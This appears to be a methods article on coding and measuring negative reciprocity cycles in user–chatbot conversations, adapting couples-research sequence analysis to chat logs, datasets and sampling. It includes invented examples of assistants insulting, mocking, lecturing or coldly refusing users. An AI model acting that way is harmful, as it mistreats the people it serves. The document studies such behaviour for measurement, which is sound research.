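# Measuring negative reciprocity cycles in multi-turn language model conversations

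## Negative reciprocity in couples, and what it means in a chatbot conversation

Negative reciprocity is the tendency of one party to a conversation to be negative more often right after the other has been negative than otherwise. Psychologists have studied it in couples since the 1970s. They record two partners talking about something they disagree on, label each thing either partner says, and count which labels follow which. If both partners have this tendency, each one's negativity can keep the other's going, which is called a negative reciprocity cycle. The same method works on a chat between a person and an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, because they also take turns.

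Two invented conversations illustrate the terms. Each has six user messages and six replies about a spreadsheet formula that fails to add up working hours.

In the scattered conversation, the user first complains that the assistant's help is always useless. The assistant asks which cell shows the error, and the user pastes in the formula. The assistant remarks that a beginner would have spotted the mistake. The user ignores this and lists the column names, and the assistant supplies a corrected formula. The user writes, "Took you long enough." The assistant explains how the formula treats blank cells, and the user asks about public holidays. The assistant replies curtly that the answer is obvious. The user asks for an example, and the assistant gives one.

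In the clustered conversation, the user politely pastes the formula, the assistant asks for the column names, the user gives them, and the assistant offers a fix, which fails. The user asks whether the assistant can read. The assistant replies that it can, and that the user left out half the details. The user tells it to stop blaming others for its mistakes, and the assistant tells the user to write a proper question next time. Then the user pastes the error message, the assistant corrects the formula, and they end with a civil exchange about public holidays.

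| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Party (U = user, A = assistant) | U | A | U | A | U | A | U | A | U | A | U | A |
| Scattered | − | 0 | 0 | − | 0 | 0 | − | 0 | 0 | − | 0 | 0 |
| Clustered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | − | − | − | − | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A *turn* is everything one party says before the other speaks. A *code* is the category a coder gives that turn, which in the simplest scheme is negative, neutral or positive. The table uses a minus sign for negative and a zero for anything else. An *exchange* is a user turn and the assistant turn that answers it. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable chatbot behaviour, counts each exchange as a single turn, so by the definition used here its conversations have twice as many turns as it reports.

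The *base rate* is the share of a party's turns that are negative, whatever came before. In both conversations it is two in six for each party, so any method that adds up or averages the negative turns will give the two conversations the same score.

To tell them apart, one has to look at *transitions*, which are pairs of an earlier and a later turn, counted by their codes. The *lag* is the number of turns between the two, so lag 1 is the other party's next turn and lag 2 is the same party's next turn. At lag 1 in the clustered conversation, the assistant is negative after both of the user's negative turns and after none of the user's four other turns. In the scattered conversation, it is negative after neither of the user's negative turns and after two of the other four. The assistant therefore shows *reciprocity* towards the user in the clustered conversation and the reverse in the scattered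 one. The evidence for reciprocity from the user towards the assistant is much weaker. In the clustered conversation, the user is negative after one of two negative assistant turns and after one of three others. This difference is unreliable with so few turns, which is why real studies pool many conversations.

In the clustered conversation, the user is hostile for the second time at turn 7. The user may be reacting to the assistant's rudeness at turn 6, or may still be angry from turn 5. The second explanation is *persistence*, a party's tendency to stay negative because it was negative before, whatever the other does. A user who stays annoyed for several messages will seem to be reacting to the assistant if it happens to answer sharply in between.

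*Escalation* is a rise in the frequency or intensity of negativity over a conversation. Neither example escalates. Each has two negative turns in its first half and two in its second, and the insults stay about equally harsh.

### How couples research came to study sequences

Early marriage research relied on interviews and questionnaires. Systematic observation of couples began only in the 1970s, in the psychologist John Gottman's laboratory and a few others, according to the Gottman Institute, which he co-founded. By Gottman's own account, the standard advice was not to study couples, because psychologists could hardly find reliable patterns in one person and studying two might be far less reliable. Gottman and Roger Bakeman used ideas from Jim Sackett to work out the mathematics for analysing sequences of behaviour, and Gottman published the results in a 1979 book on marital interaction.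 He found sequences that distinguished happy couples from unhappy ones.

Unhappy couples are more negative overall, so researchers need to look at the order of behaviors, not just the totals, to measure whether partners respond to each other's negativity. The University of Oregon's *Lecture Plan*, a set of teaching notes on these methods, illustrates this with a student who touches their face a quarter of the time. That base rate doesn't show whether the student does it more often just after the lecturer calls on them. The notes make the same distinction for couples. In "base-rate reciprocity", couples with a very negative husband also tend to have a very negative wife. This could hold even if neither ever responded to the other, say because both had had a bad week. In sequential reciprocity, one partner's negativity is more likely after the other's.

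By 2001 there were nearly 200 observational studies of couples. Typically, these studies had a couple talk alone in a room for 10 to 15 minutes about each of one or two areas of conflict. Heyman's sceptical review, *Observation of Couple Conflicts*, found a handful of results that held up across coding systems and countries. Distressed partners are more hostile than others from the start of the conversation, and more likely to reciprocate and escalate a partner's hostility. They are also worse at "editing" (holding back a retort), so their loops of negative reciprocity run longer. The people in these studies were mostly middle-class volunteers of European descent, so the norms may not apply to other groups.

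Laboratory studies may also understate how negative couples are and how much they reciprocate negativity. Gottman and Krokoff report a 1979 finding that partners showed much more negative emotion, and reciprocated it more, at home with no observer present than in the laboratory.

Negative reciprocity also differs among unhappy couples. *Negative Reciprocity and Communication in Couples With a Violent Husband* compared 29 couples with a violent husband, 15 distressed but nonviolent couples and 13 happy couples. It used lag-sequential analysis, which counts how often one code follows another and compares the counts with chance. The violent couples were significantly more likely to engage in negative reciprocity than either of the other groups, and the wives reciprocated as readily as the husbands.

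### What a full cycle needs

A cycle requires both partners to answer in kind. Suppose an insult from the user raises the chance of a negative assistant turn from 5% to 10%, and a negative assistant turn raises the chance of another insult from 10% to 40%. The user reacts strongly to negative turns, but the first insult makes such a turn only five percentage points more likely, so its effect through the assistant's reply is to add 1.5 points (5% of 30) to the chance that the user's next turn is an insult. The strength of the cycle is the product of the two effects, so an assistant that almost never answers in kind comes close to breaking it.

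In couples both links seem to be present. The Oregon notes reproduce figures from a 1980 study by Gottman in which the same couples had two discussions. Where one spouse tended to answer negativity with negativity in one discussion, the other spouse tended to do so in the other discussion, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.54. An experiment in which the winner of each round chose how strong a blast to deliver gives some reason to care about the pair as well as the individual. As *Both partners' negative emotion drives aggression during couples' conflict* reports, blasts were stronger when either partner showed strong negative emotion, and stronger again when both did. (This is about emotion shown together, so it says little about who was answering whom.)

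Chatbot research has so far studied the links one at a time. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, sent eight models scripted series of five user messages that grew steadily more abusive. The messages did not depend on the assistant's replies, so the design can show only how assistants react to users. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, studied how real users react to assistants, including whether user hostility becomes more likely after an assistant apologises. No study yet appears to measure both directions in live conversation between people and chatbots.

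### More negative, more reciprocal, escalating

Couples researchers test these three claims separately, though people often conflate them. In *Does Coercive Process Play a Role in Teen Dating Violence?*, Mitnick, Slep and colleagues (2026) observed 209 teenage couples and tested separate hypotheses about the ratio of hostile to non-hostile behaviour and the tendency of one partner's hostility to follow the other's. A pair can score high on the ratio and low on the tendency, as the scattered conversation does on a small scale. A pair can also be negative very rarely yet respond to negativity with negativity every time.

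With chatbots, the confusion can lead to blaming the model for provoking harassment that the user started. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of conversations with user harassment varied thirteenfold across 24 models. The models differed mainly in who used them and for what purpose, since most of the spread was already present in the user's first turn, before the model had replied. First-turn harassment ranged from 0.20% to 7.03%, while harassment after a reply ranged only from 0.34% to 2.26%.

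A conversation can escalate without negative reciprocity. *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (2026) scored conversations between assistants and simulated users from −2 (significant escalation) to +2 (significant de-escalation) by comparing the end with the beginning. With the most resistant simulated user, assistants without special instructions had negative average scores. Reciprocity could produce that result, but so could a simulated user who gets angrier as the problem drags on, no matter how the assistant behaves. The score can't distinguish these explanations because it only compares the end of the conversation with the beginning.

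### How an assistant differs from a spouse

Couples bring years of shared history to an argument. Heyman describes how distressed partners come to hear even neutral remarks as attacks, and a coder who watches one argument is seeing only the latest of many. Most chatbot conversations are short and start with no shared history. The collection that Zeng and colleagues studied, from a website where people try out and compare models, has 777,453 English conversations and 1,498,473 user turns, or just under two exchanges per conversation. In two exchanges, the user replies to the assistant only once. The collection also doesn't identify users, so a researcher can't find the same person on another day. This matters because in one small study that Heyman reviews, which filmed 14 couples twice, a week apart, 26% of the variation in total negative behaviour came from particular couples behaving differently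 on the two occasions.

Another difference from couples is that developers train assistants to be polite. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) observes that humans often struggle to apologise, whereas chatbots do not. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots talked with people who had posted toxic comments. Participants trolled or were hostile in 21% of the conversations, but the chatbots typically stayed calm. The tendency towards politeness can also create a cycle of positive reciprocity. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes two models debating school uniforms that stopped disagreeing and ended up thanking and praising each other in near-identical phrases.

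Openly hostile assistant turns will be rare, and any negativity may look like withdrawal. In Guey and colleagues' abusive scripts, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had flatly ended its participation in 24 of 48 conversations by the last message. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 never did, but in 42 of 48 it stepped back while leaving the user a way to resume. The coding scheme determines whether either kind of reply counts as negative, which will affect how much reciprocity researchers find.

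The user and the assistant also have unequal roles. In Mitnick and colleagues' study, each teenager picked issues to raise and got a ten-minute discussion of them. In a chat, the user sets the task and judges the result, while the assistant has no complaints to raise. There is little reason to expect the user and the assistant to have similar base rates of negativity, or to reciprocate it equally strongly, and averaging the two directions would hide the difference of interest.

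The unit being coded can be much larger in a chatbot conversation than in couples research. Gottman's laboratory at one point summed its codes over six-second blocks, whereas a single assistant turn can run to hundreds of words. In that turn the assistant might apologise, decline part of the request, object to the user's tone and then fix the code, and the simplest coding scheme would give all of that one label.

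Partners in a laboratory couples study usually stay until the session ends, but a chatbot user can easily close the window, and many do. In the coding chats studied in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), repeated failures led users to break off abruptly, and many of the hostile participants in *Taming Toxic Talk* gave up. The record then stops at the point where a couples researcher would most want to keep watching. A short run of negative turns may therefore mean either that the conversation recovered or that the user left.

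The last difference is that researchers can routinely replay a chatbot conversation from a chosen point, provided the same version of the model is still available. They can't return a couple to the same minute of an argument to see what would have happened if the wife had said something kinder. With a chatbot, they can save the conversation up to the user's insult, collect a hundred replies, then replace the insult with a civil message that has the same content and collect a hundred more. Everything earlier is identical, so a clear difference in the rate of negative replies comes from the replaced message. Guey and colleagues ran each of their scripts three times per model, and *EUDAIMONIA* had models continue real ChatGPT conversations from a chosen point. This method works only for the assistant's half of the cycle, because the human can't start over.

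Negative reciprocity can be coded without knowing what, if anything, a model feels, because a code describes a turn as a coder reads it. Guey and colleagues call their labels "properties of generated text, not claims about internal states". Researchers who study sequences of human behavior are similarly cautious about motives. Mitnick and colleagues note that two teenagers who trade insults may be fighting for dominance, retaliating, trying to stop the other from going further, or just failing to control themselves. Each of these could produce the same transition counts.

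## Choosing the conversations and preparing them for coding

To find a negative reciprocity cycle, researchers need conversations in which each party can react to the other. Of the four kinds they use, only logs of real use include a human who can respond to what the assistant just wrote.

| Source | Can the assistant react to the user? | Can the user react to the assistant? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
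| Logs of real use | Yes | Yes | Most are very short, and hostility is rare |
| Simulated users with a persona | Yes | Only as far as the instructions allow | The user may not behave like a person |
| Replayed human disputes | Yes | No | The human turns are fixed |
| Self-play | Both parties are models | Both parties are models | There is no human |

In a replay, the researcher takes a recorded argument between two people and gives a model one person's turns, one at a time, so that the model answers in place of the other person. Replays are good for measuring how assistants react, because the anger is real and every model faces the same turns. But no cycle can form, because each human turn answers what the original partner said, even if the model has just apologised. The transition counts can still look like those of a cycle. The model may turn sharp during a heated stretch of the recording,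 and the next human turn will be hostile too, but it would have been hostile whatever the model said. Researchers therefore shouldn't compute the user's reciprocity from a replay or from scripted abuse like that used by Guey and colleagues.

In self-play, copies of a model talk to each other. A cycle can form, and the conversation can run for as long as the researcher likes. But the results show how a model treats something that writes like itself. Developers also train models to be polite, so both sides will tend to be polite.

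### Logs of real use

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, recorded on a free website between April and August 2023. Most users were hobbyists and researchers trying out models, and almost half the conversations were with one open model, Vicuna-13B. The dataset is useful for comparing how users treated different models under the same conditions, but it is a poor guide to how people treat assistants now, because the models are several generations old and the users were often testing them.

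*WildChat* (2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to let researchers collect their chats. The later open release, *WildChat-4.8M*, has 3,199,860 conversations, all of which two automatic toxicity detectors passed as clean. *WildChat-4.8M-Full* has 4,743,336, but to get access, researchers must explain in detail why they need the toxic ones. Anyone studying hostility needs the full version, since the open one leaves out about a third of the conversations, including the most openly hostile. The full version also has scrambled IP addresses, which researchers can use to roughly link one person's chats.

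A newer approach is to gather conversations that users published through a "share" link. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 of these from five services, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. They average 4.62 exchanges, compared with 2.02 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1.61 in the open WildChat. The most current collection, *sharetrawl*, extends *ShareChat* and adds new conversations weekly. By September 2026 it had 244,484 conversations from nine services, with roughly ten turns each.

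People choose what to share, and *sharetrawl* warns that they pick what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous". Yan and colleagues point out that WildChat has a different bias, because its users knew that researchers would collect their chats. The same detector flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat and only 2.9% in ShareChat, even though that knowledge might be expected to make WildChat users more polite. Shared conversations can show that a cycle is possible and what one looks like, but not how common cycles are.

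### Simulated users with a persona

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, tested chatbots on emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations with simulated users. They started from 298 existing dialogues on subjects ranging from serious crime to small talk. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract a persona from each: the user's background, emotional vocabulary, habits (such as hostility or avoidance), attitude to the assistant, stance on responsibility, and goal. A language model then played each persona in six-turn conversations with GPT-4o, two versions of Meta's Llama, and two models tuned for prosocial or emotional conversation. They ran every pairing with and without "emotion pacing", producing 2,980 conversations.

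Pacing is a schedule that sets what the simulated user should do at each stage. In a six-turn conversation, the user raises a morally awkward situation at turn 1, passes judgement and backs away from responsibility at turn 2, voices blame or frustration at turn 3, challenges the assistant directly at turn 4, and wearily restates their position at turns 5 and 6.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then looked for "breakdowns" in the assistant's behaviour. Pacing raised the share of GPT-4o's conversations with at least one breakdown from 64% to 77%, and Llama 3's from 79% to 91%. The smallest model, Cosmo-3B, broke down in 96% even without it. Three people who checked 100 of the labelled conversations judged the labels appropriate in 92 by majority vote. However, their agreement with each other was only 0.26 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. (This measure tends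 to come out low when nearly all the verdicts are the same, as here.)

The high breakdown rates don't imply that the assistants became hostile. These breakdowns include repeating a refusal word for word and staying flat while the user gets angrier. An assistant that stays flat may be a disappointing listener, but it isn't returning the user's anger, as it would in a negative reciprocity cycle. On respectful tone, GPT-4o averaged 8.4 out of 10 and the three Llama-based models averaged about 7.8 or more.

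Deng and colleagues didn't compare their simulated users with real ones, and they say the simulator isn't meant "to replicate real users in full fidelity". Two of them rated how well the source dialogue supported each of 50 personas, and the averages ranged from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 5 depending on the trait. According to an emotion classifier, the simulated users' anger and disgust peaked around turns 3 and 4 in conversations with pacing. This shows that the simulator followed its schedule, but not that real users' emotions would follow the same one.

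The schedule is a serious problem for measuring reciprocity. It depends on the turn number, so the user gets angrier at turn 3 whether the assistant has been kind or rude. The simulator sees the conversation and can adjust its wording to the assistant, but the direction of its mood is already set. Without pacing, the mood could respond to the assistant, but it hardly changed. In both conditions, the instructions required an adversarial tone and no user could leave. A simulation of the user's half of the cycle would have to let the user calm down or leave, and researchers would then have to compare how often that happens with real logs.

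### Why length limits everything

A conversation of *n* exchanges has *n* transitions from user to assistant but only *n* − 1 from assistant to user, so a conversation with one exchange contains no information about the user's half of the cycle. Researchers also need lag-2 transitions to separate reciprocity from persistence, and a conversation of *n* exchanges has *n* − 1 of these for each party.

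Most conversations are like this. In the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, where conversations average just under two exchanges, about 70% of conversations have no transition from assistant to user. The rest have about three each, which make up the 721,020 transitions that Zeng and colleagues found.

Hostility is rare, so few of those transitions are likely to start from a negative assistant turn. If one assistant turn in a thousand is negative, about 720 would, or fewer than 30 for each of the 25 models. Researchers would need to split even those by whether the user was already hostile.

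The shared collections contain fewer long conversations than their averages suggest. ShareChat conversations have a mean of 4.62 exchanges but a median of 2, so at least half contain at most one user reply to the assistant. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used 98,007 conversations from ShareChat and WildChat to study how users question chatbots' answers, but only 18,847 had five or more replies of the kind they needed.

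### Preparing the transcripts

The first step is to put the turns in order and pair them. If a user sends two messages before the assistant answers, they count as one turn. Researchers should keep the last assistant turn even though nothing follows it. Biswas and Lin dropped unanswered assistant turns, which makes sense for studying replies, but here it would hide cases where a rude answer drove the user away. They also ran some analyses on adjacent pairs only and others that skipped replies outside their categories. Skipping is risky for studying reciprocity because the "next" turn might then come several turns later.

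Two adjacent turns may also be far apart in time. In ShareChat, users took 26 minutes on average to reply to ChatGPT, even after Yan and colleagues removed the most extreme delays. A user who returns after a long break may have calmed down for reasons unrelated to the assistant, so the gap is worth recording where timestamps exist.

Some users in LMSYS-Chat-1M were talking to two models side by side, and Zeng and colleagues note that the release doesn't mark which conversations came from anonymous two-model battles. An insult that follows a civil reply may therefore be a reaction to the other model's reply.

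Many chat services let users regenerate a reply or edit their own message and continue from there. Either action creates a branch, and a shared page usually shows only the branch the user kept. Pressing "regenerate" after a curt reply is a reaction to the assistant, but it leaves no user turn to code. Researchers who have all the branches should code only the one the user continued, because mixing branches would create transitions that never happened. They should also record how many replies the user discarded.

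Pasted text is a common reason for wrongly coding a user as hostile. A user who asks for help with an angry email isn't angry at the assistant. Zeng and colleagues searched for hostile phrases. In turns of more than 800 characters, they counted most kinds of phrase only if they appeared in the first 400 characters or the last 200. This removed between a fifth and a quarter of the matches for profanity, insults, threats and sexual coercion. But they checked only the first match, so they would miss a user who pasted an email containing profanity and then swore at the assistant below it. Human coders can do better if they mark the pasted part and code the rest.

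Role-play needs separate treatment because the user may have asked for the hostility, for example by telling the assistant to play a sneering pirate. The safest course is to mark where the role-play starts and stops and leave those turns out of the main analysis. Discarding the whole conversation would lose any real argument that follows, such as a complaint that the assistant played the pirate badly.

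A system prompt (standing instructions to the model that the user usually doesn't see) can produce the same effect without appearing in the transcript. It can also spoil comparisons between models. Deng and colleagues instructed four of their five chatbots to be prosocial and sensitive, but ran Cosmo-3B without those instructions. The missing prompt may partly explain Cosmo-3B's poor tone score. Researchers running their own conversations should use the same prompt throughout, and those using existing logs should at least record the service and the model version.

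Duplicates make a dataset look larger than it is. Among the user turns that Zeng and colleagues' detectors flagged, 37.4% were exact copies of an earlier one. Many were jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to ignore its safety rules, which people copy from each other. Zheng and colleagues suspect that scripts submitted some of the repeated material in batches. Removing duplicates by their opening prompt is better than removing them turn by turn, because thousands of users will independently write "that's wrong" in the middle of a conversation, and those are separate events.

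Refusals should stay in the data with their own label, so that the researcher can run the analysis with and without them. Users often react badly to refusals, and whether a refusal counts as negative depends on the coding scheme.

### Sampling long or hostile conversations

A random sample contains so few usable transitions that most researchers will want to select long or hostile conversations, but either choice can distort the result.

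Long conversations leave out people who got their answer quickly and people who gave up after one bad reply. Zeng and colleagues followed a fixed group of conversations that lasted at least twelve user turns. This ensures that a change between turn 2 and turn 12 isn't just the result of users dropping out, but the finding applies only to people who keep going that long.

Researchers usually find hostile conversations by filtering on an automatic score. LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023), a collection of user messages labelled for toxicity, set aside 4,668 of 7,599 messages because they scored low, and had the rest labelled by hand. This saves a lot of labour, but contempt without swear words tends to score low, and polite contempt is probably the form of negativity most likely to come from an assistant. Filters also let in irrelevant material. Zeng and colleagues checked messages that only a moderation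 system had flagged for harassment or hate, and found that just 8% were aimed at the assistant. In *sharetrawl*, most of the conversations flagged as harmful are labelled "misinformation".

A worse mistake is to select conversations by the outcome under study. Suppose 1,000 users insult an assistant once, and the assistant answers sharply in 50 cases, or 5%. A researcher who keeps only the conversations in which both parties were hostile will have just those 50 and find that the assistant answered sharply every time. Selecting on the user's first turn avoids this, because the assistant hasn't yet replied. The researcher then follows every selected conversation to its end, along with a random sample of conversations with civil openings for comparison.

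To study the user's half, sampling should start from an assistant turn, chosen without looking at what the user did next. In both cases, it helps to record each conversation's chance of selection so that the analysis can weight the sample back to the full collection. The sample should also include some conversations that the filter rejected. For *sharetrawl*, a stronger model checked 2,000 conversations that the first filter had rejected and flagged only one. This suggests that the first filter missed little that the stronger model would catch, but the check can't detect hostility that both models would miss.

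### Who ended the conversation

A transcript may stop after a hostile turn because the user left in anger, got what they needed, or opened a new chat to start afresh. If the transcript comes from a shared link, the user may have continued the conversation after publishing it. In a simulation, the researcher ended it. Counting all of these endings as a return to calm will make negativity look easier to escape than it is. Researchers call an ending that hides the outcome *censoring*, and using the statistical methods for it requires knowing, as far as possible, who ended the conversation and why.

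Logs rarely record why a user left, but one clue is whether the assistant had done what the user asked. Yan and colleagues had a language model list each user's aims and judge whether the assistant had met them, and its judgements agreed with human ones 87% of the time. After an argument, a user who leaves with a working formula probably has a different reason for leaving from one who leaves without it, though this is still a guess.

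The assistant can also end the conversation. In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to close a chat in its consumer apps, which it described as a last resort for users who stay abusive after several attempts to redirect them. The user can't add to the closed chat but can start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on sustained and needless abuse of its models, which took effect on November 12. Business Standard reported that the ban applies only in extreme cases.

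The chats that an assistant closes are the ones where a cycle would be most visible. If the assistant closes a chat after the fifth insult, there can't be a sixth, so that model's logs will lack the longest runs of hostility. A researcher comparing it with a model that can't close chats might conclude that the first model's users calm down sooner. Coders should therefore distinguish chats the assistant closed from chats the user left. They should also distinguish them from chats where the assistant only writes that it is done talking, since the user can still reply.

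## Writing a coding scheme for user and assistant turns

A coding scheme is a list of codes with rules for choosing between them. Couples researchers have refined such schemes over decades, and a scheme for chatbots can reuse many of their distinctions. But they wrote their rules for two people who can see and hear each other and interact as equals, so some of those rules lead to the wrong code in a chat.

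### The two main couples systems

The Marital Interaction Coding System (MICS) codes behaviours such as criticising, denying responsibility, compromising and smiling. Researchers at the University of Oregon developed it in the late 1960s, and it grew to 40 codes. Researchers usually combined the codes into broader categories for analysis, so a later version has coders choose the category directly. *Rapid Marital Interaction Coding System, 2nd Generation* (Heyman, Wojda and colleagues, 2015) uses seven categories: high- and low-intensity hostility, constructive problem discussion, low- and high-intensity positivity, sadness, and "other". Coders give each partner one code for roughly every five seconds of talk.

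The Specific Affect Coding System (SPAFF) codes emotions. Gottman and Krokoff used it in 1989 to split negative emotion into anger, contempt, fear, sadness and whining. *Applying affect coding and dynamical systems mathematical modeling* studies a therapist and his client using a version with 20 codes, which coders apply second by second. Twelve of the codes are negative, including contempt (mocking or belittling), belligerence (trying to pick a fight) and defensiveness (deflecting blame).

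Suppose a wife says that her husband never washes the dishes. A MICS coder would record a criticism, while a SPAFF coder might choose criticism, contempt, anger or whining, depending on how she said it.

Text lacks much of this evidence, including eye-rolling, sour looks and sighs. In Heyman and colleagues' manual, a remark that the couple never communicate is coded as problem discussion if the voice is neutral and as hostility if it is exasperated. Coders working from text also cannot use the MICS codes for negative voice tone, smiles, laughter and physical contact. Among the SPAFF codes, anger, tension, sadness and whining probably lose the most evidence, because people often show them without naming them. Lougheed and Hollenstein (2014), in *Specific Affect Coding System Manual*, cut SPAFF to five codes and still score all of them mainly on displayed emotion. Stonewalling also takes a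 different form in chatbot conversations, because it usually involves a listener staring silently into space, and every chatbot turn contains words.

Criticism, contempt, belligerence and defensiveness are easier to code from text, because the wording often reveals them. In *Affective Behavior in Parent Couples Undergoing Couple Therapy*, Liekmeier, Darwiche and colleagues (2021) coded nonverbal behaviour and words in separate steps. Their negative codes for words were criticism, defensiveness, domineering, stonewalling, interruption, contempt and belligerence. A chatbot researcher could start from that list and drop interruption, since the user and chatbot take turns. Raters in *Dyadic Coping and Its Underlying Neuroendocrine Mechanisms* agreed more closely on verbal codes than on nonverbal ones, which is encouraging for text-only coding, although they could hear the speakers' tone.

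*ConflictLens* (Chun, Zhang and Xia, 2025) applies such codes to plain text. This training tool simulates a 15-turn argument between partners and has the user label each line with one of 11 negative behaviours. Three experts found the tool clear, but the paper reports no test of whether two users would choose the same labels.

### Correction is not hostility

Erdal's (2025) master's thesis, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, examined how users tell a chatbot that it is wrong. Erdal searched almost a million WildChat conversations, found 24 in which a user pursued a factual error over several turns, and analysed six of them closely. These users contradicted the chatbot, tested it with questions they could already answer, asked whether it had hallucinated or deceived them, or complained to it directly.

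One user asked for a paragraph on a Canadian court case about a patient's right to stop treatment. The chatbot described a different dispute, and the user replied "that is incorrect" and said what the case was about. The chatbot apologised and agreed, but then described a woman in a persistent vegetative state whose relatives disagreed about her care. The user objected that the patient had made the choice herself. The chatbot apologised again and said she was in a coma. It described the case correctly after the user pasted in a long passage about it. A few turns later the user wrote "thanks", then returned after 11 hours to continue the same conversation.

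If disagreement counted as negative, this user would have three negative turns in a row. The couples manual gives some support for counting it that way. When partners merely repeat their positions, one saying "two weeks ago" and the other "months ago", Heyman and colleagues code the repetition as low-intensity hostility. Erdal also cites research on human conversation which found that blunt correction is rare because people usually soften it. But a chatbot user has good reason to be brief, and this exchange shows little sign of anger.

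The corrections in another conversation are sharper. A user quoted a hymn, rejected the chatbot's first two guesses at its title without giving the right one, and then typed the title in capitals. Erdal compares withholding the answer to an antagonistic tactic people use on each other, and the capitals to yelling. The user was probably irritated, but every message was still about the hymn. A scheme therefore needs a code for blunt complaints, separate from contempt and insults, and a way to record that one complaint is angrier than another.

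Erdal's sample can't show how often corrections turn hostile. It excluded conversations in which detectors flagged more than a fifth of the turns as toxic, and most of the 24 conversations came from a search for consecutive chatbot apologies. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may make fewer of the errors that users correct.

### A list of codes

The scheme below has five codes for users and nine for assistants. The last column gives a simpler version, coded as negative (−), neutral (0) or positive (+).

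| Party | Code | When to use it | Invented example | Merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | Insult or threat | Abuses or threatens the assistant | "You're an idiot." | − |
| User | Contempt | Mocks or belittles it without open abuse | "Can you even read?" | − |
| User | Complaint | Says bluntly that an answer is wrong or bad | "Wrong again." | 0 |
| User | Repair or thanks | Thanks, apologises or eases the tension | "Sorry, long day." | + |
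| User | Neutral | Anything else | "Make it shorter." | 0 |
| Assistant | Insult | Abuses the user | "That was a stupid question." | − |
| Assistant | Sarcasm | Mocks the user indirectly | "What a surprise, another typo." | − |
| Assistant | Lecturing | Gives unrequested advice on how to behave | "Patience gets better results." | − |
| Assistant | Defensiveness | Shifts the blame for a problem to the user | "I only used what you typed." | − |
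| Assistant | Cold refusal | Declines or withdraws, with no way forward | "I won't continue." | − |
| Assistant | Apology without a fix | Apologises but leaves the problem as it was | "Sorry about that," then the same answer | 0 |
| Assistant | Apology with a fix | Apologises and changes what was wrong | "Sorry, it should be 40." | + |
| Assistant | Warmth | Shows kindness beyond routine politeness | "That sounds like a hard week." | + |
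| Assistant | Neutral | Anything else | "Here is the list." | 0 |

Each turn gets exactly one code. If a turn fits several codes, it gets the one highest in the table.

"Negative" here means hostile or dismissive towards the other party, not unhappy. *Attachment in Couples Coping with Cancer* (Ramos, Leo et al., 2023) similarly distinguishes "hard" negative emotions, such as anger and disgust, from "soft" ones, such as sadness and fear. A message from a user in tears over a lost file shows soft emotion, so it gets a neutral code unless it also attacks the assistant.

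Routine politeness shouldn't count as warmth. Many assistants end their answers by saying they hope they helped, and if that counted, nearly every assistant turn would be coded as positive. Routine apologies cause a similar problem. Erdal could find arguments by searching for "apolog" near the start of two chatbot turns in a row, because the chatbot so often began its replies to complaints with an apology. The scheme therefore separates apologies by whether anything changed.

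A coder decides whether an apology came with a fix by comparing the new answer with the complaint. In the court case, the chatbot told the user "You are correct" and then contradicted the user. A coder who doesn't know the law can still recognize this as an apology without a fix.

In a study of sequences, the coder should also code each turn using only that turn and the ones before it, without looking at the user's next turn to see whether the fix worked. If an angry reply makes an apology count as a failure, failed apologies will precede anger by definition, and the analysis will find a link that the coders created. The couples manual allows some coding based on later turns. For example, it codes a husband's remark that his wife hates washing dishes as hostile only if she denies it.

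### Hard cases

The coder should distinguish harsh criticism of an answer from contempt for the assistant in general. "That's garbage" is about an answer, and so is "you got it wrong again", despite the "you". "You're useless" is about the assistant, so it counts as contempt. An accusation of lying also counts as contempt because it goes beyond pointing out a mistake, but asking whether the chatbot hallucinated is neutral. The couples manual similarly distinguishes disapproving of a partner's behaviour from suggesting that the partner is defective, although it treats both as hostile. It makes sense to be more lenient about criticism of a chatbot's answers, because users have to judge them to get anything useful done.

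The coding scheme should be similarly lenient with instructions. The couples manual counts commands such as "Stop it!" as low-intensity hostility because they put one partner in the position of a parent, but telling a chatbot what to do is the normal way to use it.

Quoted or fictional abuse gets a negative code only if it targets the other party in the conversation, so an insult inside a pasted email or a short story gets none. A user's request for a poem about how stupid the assistant is counts as contempt, even though the poem is fiction, because the assistant is the target. Quoting the other party's words back to mock them also counts as contempt, as it does when coding couples' conversations.

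When profanity isn't aimed at anyone, the coder can delete the swear word and code what remains. "Why won't the damn formula add up?" becomes an ordinary question, because the user is swearing at the formula and not at the assistant. This also departs from the couples manual, where swearing can decide the code. In one of its examples, a wife says that she has severely lowered her expectations of the relationship, and the coder records sadness. Her husband says the same with a swear word added, and the coder records hostility. That reading makes sense in a marriage, because the expectations are about the other person.

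A firm boundary is neutral if it is polite, objects to what the user did rather than who they are, and leaves a way to continue. An assistant that says it won't respond to insults but will gladly fix the formula meets all three conditions. One that only announces that it is finished has given a cold refusal. By this rule, most of the final replies that Guey and colleagues collected from Claude Fable 5 under abuse would probably be neutral, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's flat endings would be negative. This is the most debatable rule in the scheme, because an assistant that politely ends an abusive conversation for good arguably isn't being hostile. Researchers should check whether their results change when they treat such endings as neutral.

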